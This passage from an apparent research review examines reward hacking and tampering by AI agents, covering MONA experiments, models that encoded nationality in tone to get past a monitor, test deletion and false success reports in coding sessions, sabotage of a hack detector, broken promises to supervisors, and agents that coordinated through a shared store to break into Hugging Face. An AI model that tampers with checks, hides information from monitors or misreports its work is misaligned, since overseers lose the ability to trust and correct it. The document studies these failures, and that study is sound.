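| Easy tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind of training with ten random seeds. Ordinary training taught the agent to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both kinds of agent tried this hack during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't simply due to its agents never finding it.

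This is a borderline case of tampering, because the designer asked the agent to write the tests and the tests were correct. But it clearly shows the mechanism: an early step weakened a later check, and the reward from that check reinforced the early step.

The table also shows that MONA's protection is modest. A one-step agent earns the same reward for easy tests as for varied ones, so it has no incentive to start writing easy tests. But if a model already had the habit, the grader in this experiment would not correct it.

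The model's starting point was also artificial. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it tried. In early versions of the experiment, the model hardly ever attempted a hack, and both kinds of training produced safe behaviour.

In the other language-model experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewrite. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most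 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five seeds, agents with ordinary training scored above that limit, and the monitor almost never penalised them. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, which meant the loan should be approved, the summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning that the applicant had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities made these agents' decisions much worse, which confirms that they depended on nationality. It made no difference to the MONA agents, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

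The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still did not mention it and used the code instead. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training began, so it discovered it could use tone long before it would have tried being open. An agent can therefore learn to hide information even if nobody punishes it for revealing any, which is awkward for anyone relying on a monitor.

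The loan agent did not alter the final check, so this was reward hacking without tampering. As with the weakened tests, the first step was worth taking only because of a reward at the second. The summary also works much like the notes a scaffold carries from one call to the next, so whole-task training can fill such notes with information that later calls use and human readers miss. This weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that a long-term scheme would have to pass through a memory people can read.

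### The blocked camera

For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. The designer wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in. Even if this took all 50 steps, the agent's total reward would be 1.5, while the intended behaviour always earned less than 1.

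This is a simple example of input tampering, and the grid is small enough for a computer to work out the best behaviour for any horizon. An agent that looked one step ahead and was guided by accurate approval pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents started blocking it only at longer horizons, which fits the earlier arithmetic.

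They also trained small neural networks by trial and error. Two of three ordinary runs learned to block the camera. The other never did, and earned much less reward as a result, so an incentive can go unused if the agent doesn't find the trick. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
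|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another run, one-step training started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned this hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. So MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

However, the approval in this grid came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in effect had the right answer. The camera result is therefore weaker evidence than the two language-model results, where the graders had no information about the hack. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned ones. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original,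 and warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

### When the outcome returns through the approval

Another loan experiment shows that a one-step update is not enough by itself. Farquhar and colleagues kept MONA's one-step training but changed the source of the approval. They gave the summary to a copy of the decision-maker with fixed weights, which accepted or rejected the loan. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary, instead of a model's rating.

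The hacking came back even though the second model was frozen. Freezing it stopped the two steps from adapting to each other, but the agent could still adapt to the frozen model. The agent learned to write warmer or colder summaries depending on nationality, and the frozen model, which had never learned any code, responded to the tone as an ordinary reader might.

Under ordinary training, the same agent found both kinds of hack. The early one needed little coordination between the steps. In the later one, which worked better, both steps had changed to suit each other, and this is the only kind the frozen model prevents.

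The incentive therefore depends on whether information about the outcome reaches the early step, by any route. This matters for ordinary practice too. Zhang's collection includes methods that estimate the value of a partial answer by sampling continuations and looking at their results. Such a method can look like step-by-step supervision and still reward an agent for setting up a later hack.

### From gaming to tampering

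All these experiments put one particular hack within easy reach. A model that has learned to game easy checks might also tamper with others it never practised on. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training can teach a model a general strategy of treating whatever evaluates it as separate from the task. They arrange hacks on a scale from wordy or flattering answers to rewriting tests and interfering with logs. The scale is useful for sorting cases, but it does not show that a model that learns the mildest hacks will go on to the most serious ones.

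Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, whose tasks McKee-Reid and colleagues later reused. They trained a language model on a series of easier tasks, where it could earn reward by flattering a user or falsifying a checklist. Then they gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests so that nobody would notice. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts, whereas about 137 cases would be expected at the trained model's rate.

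Training the model not to game the easier tasks made it edit its reward less often but did not stop it entirely. Heath treats the experiment as evidence that language models can progress from flattery to tampering. However, the model tampered very rarely, and Denison and colleagues had designed the tasks to lead from one to the other. McKee-Reid and colleagues likewise saw a model edit its reward only after they had changed its weights.

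MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They told a model about several ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable. One cheat stopped the test program early and made it report success. Another changed the testing tool so that it marked every test as passed, which is plainly reward tampering.

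The model learned the cheats, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time, which would have weakened a later check. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it went on misbehaving in agentic tasks.

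When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the model cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't alone explain why the misbehaviour spread beyond cheating. How the model understood what it was doing must also have mattered.

This is the best evidence so far that tampering learned in realistic training can spread. But we can learn little from it about the effect of the training horizon, because the researchers did not compare training on whole tasks with step-by-step training, and they themselves supplied the model's knowledge of the cheats.

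Çağatan and Zhao tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of grid games before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models with GRPO on episodes of up to 50 moves. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, the designer wants the agent never to take a shortcut, but the shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The table compares the measured reward with a hidden score for the intended behaviour. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Absent Supervisor, the results after training come from the two runs out of three that did not stall.

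| Game and model size | Measured, before | Intended, before | Measured, after | Intended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24.2 | −23.1 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35.2 | −28.7 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50.0 | −56.0 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | about 40 | about 25 |

In Boat Race, all the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement produced the gap between the measured and intended scores, since the untrained models showed no such gap. That is correct, but the untrained models could hardly play at all, and training also raised their intended score, though by less than the measured one. So part of what training added was the competence to hack, and a more capable model might have hacked without the training.

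The failures were hard to remove. Finer credit assignment made no difference, because the agents never tried the safe route and had no good example to learn from. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the agents' use of the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. In Island Navigation, a game with no gap between the measured and intended scores, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because they lost fewer points by drowning early than by wandering.

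None of this training involved tampering. The only game that involves it is Tomato Watering, which has a bucket that makes every plant look watered, and Çağatan and Zhao tried this game only on larger models that they did not train. GPT-5-mini had a measured score of 13.3 and an intended score of 3.4, a gap they consider consistent with exploiting the false view. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

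This result is weak evidence of a tendency to tamper, because the prompts did not mention the goal or the reward. A model that stepped onto the bucket by accident would get the same scores as one that did so on purpose. In another game, one model scored well on safety because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for something to collect. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race raised its intended score from −9.1 to 22.0, so some of what looked like gaming came from not knowing the task.

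The Boat Race trick also yields reward within two moves. A learner with a very short horizon would find it too, so we can't attribute the result specifically to training on whole tasks.

### What training has to find first

Reinforcement can strengthen only what the agent has already tried. Suppose a way of tampering takes three unusual steps, each with a 1% chance of being taken when needed, and is rewarded only at the end. The whole sequence occurs about once in a million attempts. In 100,000 practice runs, it has about a 10% chance of occurring at all, and one success might not be enough to establish the habit. Deleting a test takes only one step, so at the same 1% chance it would occur about 1,000 times.

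This may be why the clearest results come from cheats that were easy to find or that researchers described to the model beforehand. But a model that can read the test code and work out how the score reaches the trainer might take all three steps together on its first attempt, rather than finding them by acting at random. Whole-task training would then reinforce the reasoning along with the steps. The experiments with grid agents and with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks cannot show how often that happens over a hundred turns.

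Researchers could settle most of this by training two copies of one language model on the same long coding tasks with identical rewards, one copy on the final result and the other step by step. Both copies would need write access to their tests, and the researchers would count how often each copy changed them. Farquhar and colleagues came closest to this comparison, but their language model took only two steps, and the only agents that could block a camera were much simpler systems with no concept of a camera. A smaller version would train the Qwen models on Tomato Watering, once counting the full episode and once counting only a single move. This would take little new work because Çağatan and Zhao have made their code public.

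## Would an agent trained this way pursue the reward itself, and how far ahead?

Training on whole tasks can make an agent tamper more often without making it seek reward. Suppose two coding agents have learned to delete failing tests, one out of habit and the other because it is a reward-seeker, meaning it chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward. As long as deleting tests earns reward, the two behave identically. If the developer then moves the scored tests to another machine, the agent with the habit keeps deleting its local copies, which gains it nothing, while the reward-seeker looks for a way into the other machine. A reward-seeker is therefore harder to stop by fixing the scoring. How much damage it might do also depends on how far ahead it looks.

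### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target, an objection the hosts of Hear This Idea put to Cohen. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He doubts that the usual kinds of reinforcement learning produce such agents.

When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. If those computations were about the trash, the robot becomes more inclined to deal with trash, and training adds no thought about reward. Suppose the robot later works out that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, and that it could press the button itself. It has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It may also foresee that pressing the button would reinforce pressing and turn it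 into a robot that no longer collects trash. If it cares about trash, it therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner argues that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, those agents need not pursue reward itself. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people try to pass on as many as they can. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If binning trash was the only way to earn reward, training favoured robots that care about trash as much as it favoured robots that care about reward.

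This reply works only where doing the intended task well also earns the most reward. In coding tasks with weak tests, code can pass without working, so an agent that cared only about working software would get less reward than one that cared about passing tests. But passing tests may still coincide with getting reward in every training episode, so we can't infer from selection that the agent cares about reward itself.

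Turner's argument also assumed that an agent starts training without thoughts about reward. But a language model's training text already covers graders, test suites and reinforcement learning. If the model reasons that the grader probably checks only the output file, and the attempt succeeds, training reinforces that reasoning too. Turner acknowledged this in 2025 and now treats it as an empirical question. Turner still distinguishes such reasoning about reward from most observed reward hacking, such as writing the expected answers into a program, which requires no interest in reward.

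### An agent in unfamiliar games

Cohen answers Turner's side in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). He accepts that an agent can become superhuman at chess by trying to win at chess, without thinking about reward. But he argues that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games cannot know beforehand what counts as success. It has to experiment, watch the score, guess what raises it, and use the remaining tries to act on that guess. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward. He thinks an agent that has found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

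His opponents replied on Twitter that people handle new games by starting with expectations about what success looks like and then adjusting them. Cohen thinks this describes the same procedure, because players use the score to work out how to adjust.

He said on the Hear This Idea podcast that people could avoid the confusion by dropping the word "reward" and speaking of observations that the agent treats as evidence about its goal. For example, a chat assistant might treat hearing "perfect, that's great" as its goal. It could pursue that goal by giving good answers or by interfering with what the microphone picks up.

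Readers of Cohen's essay objected that a player can want to win without wanting a score obtained by cheating. Someone learning a new game uses the score to find out that coins are good and spikes are bad, but may still not want to edit the saved score. In effect, this player maximises the score they would have got without cheating. Another reader compared the agent to a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he cares about.

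Cohen replied that the agent's deeper motive is irrelevant, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. But motive matters once a cheat is available, because the two kinds of player then act differently. The video-game argument shows that a versatile agent must be able to work out what raises its score, but not that it would prefer a falsified score to an honest one.

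Which player emerges depends on the practice tasks. Suppose honest play earns a reward of 0.6 per game, and one game in ten allows a cheat that earns 1.

| Practice games | Fair player's average | Cheating player's average |
|---|---|---|
| No game has a cheat | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One in ten has a cheat, and it works | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| One in ten has a cheat, and the trainer catches it and gives 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

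If a task has no cheats, training favours neither player, and which one the model becomes depends on what it learned beforehand. Training steadily favours the cheating player when cheats work, as they do in coding tasks with editable or faulty tests. Turner's argument is therefore least reassuring about the agents that developers train most.

Cohen also disputes the comparison with evolution, which he considers a slow and clumsy optimizer. A training algorithm can discard unrewarding behaviour much faster. If it has a model of the world, it can also prepare an agent for situations that have not yet arisen, whereas evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks. The difference in speed is real, but the advantage of preparing for new situations applies less to methods such as GRPO, which learn from attempts the model actually makes.

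### Motives that earn the same reward

Turner and Cohen describe motives that might earn equal reward in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare such motives. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, or computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To judge a motive, one draws a causal diagram from the agent's actions, through test results and reward, to the pattern's influence on the finished AI. One then asks whether an agent with that motive would act in ways that lead, through these steps, to more influence.

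In the simplest version of the diagram, three groups of motives do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers pursue their own selection or one of its immediate causes. Reward-seekers belong here.
- Schemers want something that lies beyond selection, such as a world full of paperclips in the distant future. They collect reward because they must survive training to bring it about.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a grader in another, which together earn as much reward as possible.

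Turner's trash-collecting robot has one of the drives that could make up a kludge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) keeps these groups and examines more members of the fitness-seeking one.

Mallen and Shlegeris also consider an agent that wants a high reward number in the log files. Editing the log doesn't help the agent survive training if the trainer takes the reward from somewhere else. But while the agent cannot edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward used in training. Training therefore strengthens a motive for tampering without ever rewarding tampering. The agent may start falsifying the log only when somebody gives it write access.

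There are reasons to expect reward-seekers, kludges and schemers. Reward-seeking works in any new task where the model can guess what the grader wants, whereas a kludge may have no suitable drive for it. But a kludge's habits act faster than reasoning about graders, and developers may use so few kinds of check that a handful of habits is enough. A huge variety of distant goals would lead a model to seek reward for now, which makes schemers more likely. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that real training is far from perfect selection. Many current models probably finish it without ever trying hacks that would have increased their reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text.

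The diagram suggests a way to tell some of these motives apart. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will try to train the tendency away. An agent that wants to keep its influence after training refuses, and so does a well-behaved agent.

The model doesn't fully account for the order of events in training, which can matter more than the final rewards. For example, an agent that gets caught at a particular hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that the model also leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. Even without these gaps, the diagram could only list candidate motives, and choosing among them would take experiments.

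### Do models act on what they believe about the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They trained the models on about 4,600 invented memos, articles and transcripts for each set of beliefs. The documents described what various parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't just describe the grader in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the description as a test and choose whatever makes it look good.

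Teaching a model what one party wanted did not work. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it because it inferred that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against somebody else. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was the gap

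(share of programs with comprehensions if the grader wants them and users want loops) − (share if users want them and the grader wants loops)

A model that gives both parties equal weight has a gap of about zero. A positive gap means that it sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method can miss a mild preference.

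They then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some longer agentic ones. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the gap between them changed much less.

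In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

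The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not create its dishonesty. But the belief that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated it, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

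Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack, and found that the training also made them side with the grader more. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results are hard to explain if reinforcement only strengthens habits. A habit of breaking promises to finish tasks should not disappear because a model has read that graders like honesty. But the results don't show that the models pursue reward for its own sake, because a model that pleases graders to protect some other goal would behave the same way. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by members of the same team, includes the question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. There is most reason to expect this if the model pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later.

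The experiments also don't show that such a model would tamper. A model that chooses a coding style to suit the grader isn't altering the grader. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of samples, but reading the script is not tampering with it. Højmark and colleagues also had no version of o3 trained step by step, so they can't tell whether the growth they found came from the length of the episodes or from reinforcement learning in general.

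The companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The article also cites evidence from Anthropic that models can attend to graders without saying so. A monitor that reads internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues report in their paper that suppressing the later Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

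### Reward within the episode

A model that pursues reward may care only about reward in the current episode. Carlsmith calls such a model a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The episode is the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimize, which may differ from what developers call an episode. For example, if developers treat each coding session as an episode but score it the next day and reinforce the session according to that score, the agent has an incentive to influence what happens overnight.

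Training on tasks of several hours therefore rewards tampering that increases total reward within those hours. In the earlier example, where altering the check takes *k* steps, tampering is worthwhile if the agent looks more than 2.5*k* steps ahead. At one step per minute, an agent in a four-hour episode could spend up to about an hour and a half altering the check and still come out ahead. In a week-long episode, it could spend nearly three days.

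Training does not, however, encourage an agent to secure reward after the episode ends. Suppose an agent alters its tests and earns a reward of 1. It could also install a program that alters the tests in every later episode, but this takes time and leaves a 2% chance that it misses the deadline and earns nothing. Its expected reward in the current episode falls to 0.98, so training discourages the installation, however much reward it would gain in later episodes. If the installation did not reduce the expected reward in the current episode, training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

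This protection could fail if the altered files carried over to later practice sessions. An agent that tends to install the program would then often start with tests that a previous session had rigged. As with the learners Krueger and colleagues studied, the correlation between past and present behaviour could lead training to reinforce the installation. Starting every practice session from a clean copy of the files prevents this.

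Carlsmith stresses that even a long episode, such as a month, is very different from an unlimited one. No training process on Earth can directly punish a model for ignoring the year five trillion, and training would select against a model that openly gave up reward this month for the sake of that year.

Longer episodes might still encourage longer-term goals indirectly, by giving a model more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and a better understanding of them. Carlsmith also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a whole month is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to stop limiting how far ahead it cares. These are guesses, and nobody has yet tested them on language models by varying only episode length.

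Training could also produce a long-term goal more directly. An overseer who wants a company to prosper might reward steps that seem likely to raise its profits ten years later. If the overseer judges well, the model may earn the most reward by really aiming at those profits. Its goal would then extend far beyond the episode, but the goal would be profit, not reward, so the model would have a reason to tamper only when tampering would raise profits.

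### Stopping the clock

The end of an episode is also an event in the world, and an agent may be able to prevent it. If Cohen's one-hour agent breaks its clock, the signal that the hour is over never comes, so the episode continues.

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a minute, so a normal hour earns 36. Breaking the clock takes ten minutes, during which the agent earns nothing. If the session then runs for *N* minutes in all, the agent earns

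0.6 × (*N* − 10)

This is more than 36 once *N* passes 70, so the sabotage gains the agent more reward than it loses if the session overruns by little more than ten minutes. After that the agent has no deadline, so it has the same reason as a far-sighted agent to defend its reward against anyone who might interrupt it.

The example depends on how the agent defines an hour. An agent that counts only sixty minutes' worth of reward gains nothing from a broken clock, but one that counts reward until the signal arrives gains a great deal. The two behave identically in every practice run with a working clock, just as the box and the camera always show the same number until somebody puts paper over the lens.

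Training would reinforce breaking the clock only if the trainer counted the extra reward. If the trainer keeps time on a separate machine and gives zero reward to any run that goes over the limit, an agent that breaks the clock to run longer loses its reward. Leaving the limit in a file the agent can edit is riskier. Sakana AI's AI Scientist tried to extend a time limit in its own code, although that limit applied to its experiments and did not mark the end of an episode.

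### Reward beyond the episode

A model might also care about reward in other episodes from the start. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), an essay to which Mallen contributed, considers near-future AIs that want reward for its own sake. It gives a 55% chance that such an AI would care only about the current episode and a 45% chance that it would also care about others. The 45% consists of 25% for AIs that hide this wider interest to stop training from removing it and 20% for AIs that don't. These figures are judgements, and they apply only if an AI wants reward for its own sake in the first place.

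Models could pick up a wider interest in reward from their training text, which usually refers to an AI by its model's name, as if all the copies were one individual. A model that thinks of itself this way might care about the reward of every copy. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model sabotaged a detector for reward hacking. This may be an example, since the detector would not have affected the model's reward in that episode. But the researchers had built that model to be a reward hacker, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models.

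When episodes affect one another, training works against an interest in reward beyond the current episode. In a method called confessions, a model finishes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for an honest account of what it did. A model that wanted to protect a hack for future use would hide it and lose that reward. Copies that share a codebase but are rewarded separately also earn less if they take time to help one another. A model trained this way may lose its wider interest or learn to conceal it. Current training seems to involve few such interactions, so a wider interest could survive.

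How far ahead a reward-seeker looks affects whether tests can catch it. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to worry about what developers do afterwards, so it should misbehave when a test really does reward misbehavior. If it also cares about later episodes, it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Developers who discard every model that fails such tests would therefore remove the short-sighted reward-seekers, which are easier to manage, and might keep the more dangerous ones that look further ahead.

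After training, the model may receive no reward at all. Mallen and Shlegeris think a reward-seeker would then probably act as if it might still be in training. If a scaffold runs a test suite and keeps calling the model until the tests pass, the model could treat that check as an obvious candidate for its reward, even though passing the tests no longer changes its weights.

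## What have the agents of 2025 and 2026 been seen to do?

Agents of 2025 and 2026 have often exploited the checks on their work, and some have tampered with them. It is harder to establish whether any has looked further ahead, as Cohen's argument predicts of an advanced agent. Their conduct falls into three grades, which would look like this for the agent fixing the login bug:

1. Exploiting the check. The agent writes code that returns the answers the tests expect, and leaves the tests alone.
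2. Tampering with the check or its inputs. The agent deletes the failing test.
3. Securing later reward. The agent leaves behind a program that will delete failing tests in future sessions.

Exploiting and tampering can both increase reward within a single task, so a model with a short horizon has enough reason to do either. Securing later reward takes effort during the current task and yields reward only after that task ends. Of the three, only securing later reward matches the original argument, in which an agent takes control of its reward and keeps it.

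Some misconduct fits none of the grades. An agent may break rules because that is the quickest way to do the task, without caring how its work is scored. Its motive is easiest to identify when doing the task and scoring well require different actions.

### Cheating in tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reports that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. Both exploiting and tampering were therefore already happening. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, and METR concluded that they understood what users wanted.

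Prompting models not to hack their reward didn't necessarily help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a table in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% of runs when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Agents also have plenty of opportunities to cheat. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports that an agent could bypass more than 15% of the checks in one benchmark of command-line tasks, and that 331 tasks across several benchmarks were confirmed to be hackable. The agents were asked to look for hacks, so these figures show how weak the checks were, not how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

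*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured that by adding a folder with the official solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, as if somebody had left it there by accident. A program recorded every time an agent opened those files, so no person or model had to judge whether it had cheated. Five models attempted each task once without a warning and once with each of four warnings. The table shows how often they opened the files.

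| Model | No warning | "There may be a vulnerability; avoid it" | "There may be an information leak; don't exploit it" | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

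(The warnings are paraphrased.)

Opening a leaked test file is exploiting, not tampering, and it may not be dishonest if there was no warning. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicates that agents should stay out, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. One run without a warning counts as a hack even though Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read a file containing the solution and offered to start again without it.

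The columns with warnings are better evidence of cheating. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list exploits they don't know about. That warning roughly halved the rate in four of the models. Some agents got around the warnings by interpreting them narrowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the official solution was an exploit and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents. After running the scripts in it, the agent reasoned that running them might not count as reading.

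Agents cheated more often on harder tasks. In runs with the vaguest warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. Many agents therefore cheated without first going through a long series of failures. But agents usually look through the available files at the start, and this folder was easy to find. The recorded rates are lower bounds on all reward hacking, since the program could detect only the planted hacks.

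### Ordinary coding sessions

Benchmarks contain planted temptations and impossible tasks, so the rates of misbehaviour they measure are a poor guide to everyday work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

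A language model judged each session against detailed rules for overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and monitor evasion, which meant weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
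| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent removed a failing test and then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. This is tampering, and it happened in ordinary use, where no training process would reward it. It could be a habit left over from training, or the model could be treating any test suite as a possible source of reward.

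Not every case of monitor evasion involved a score. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, which avoids a review but doesn't necessarily improve the result of any check. The true rate of severe tampering in SWE-chat may therefore be well below 1.9%, though that figure leaves out milder cases. The near-zero rates in Transluce's own sessions suggest that the rate depends heavily on the users, the tasks or the models.

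Individual users have published many more accounts. Zhang links to some of them, including reports of agents that faked experimental results and of one that apologised for cheating and then cheated again. These accounts are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because people rarely post about uneventful sessions. They often show only part of what happened. An agent's apology is also poor evidence of its motive, since a model can write a convincing but false explanation of its behaviour.

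METR's own collection is more systematic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 cases of agents from several large developers going against what their users wanted, escaping from test environments or inventing results. The problem therefore isn't confined to one company, but we can't calculate a rate from these cases either without knowing how many runs were uneventful.

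### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

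Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. It had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board.

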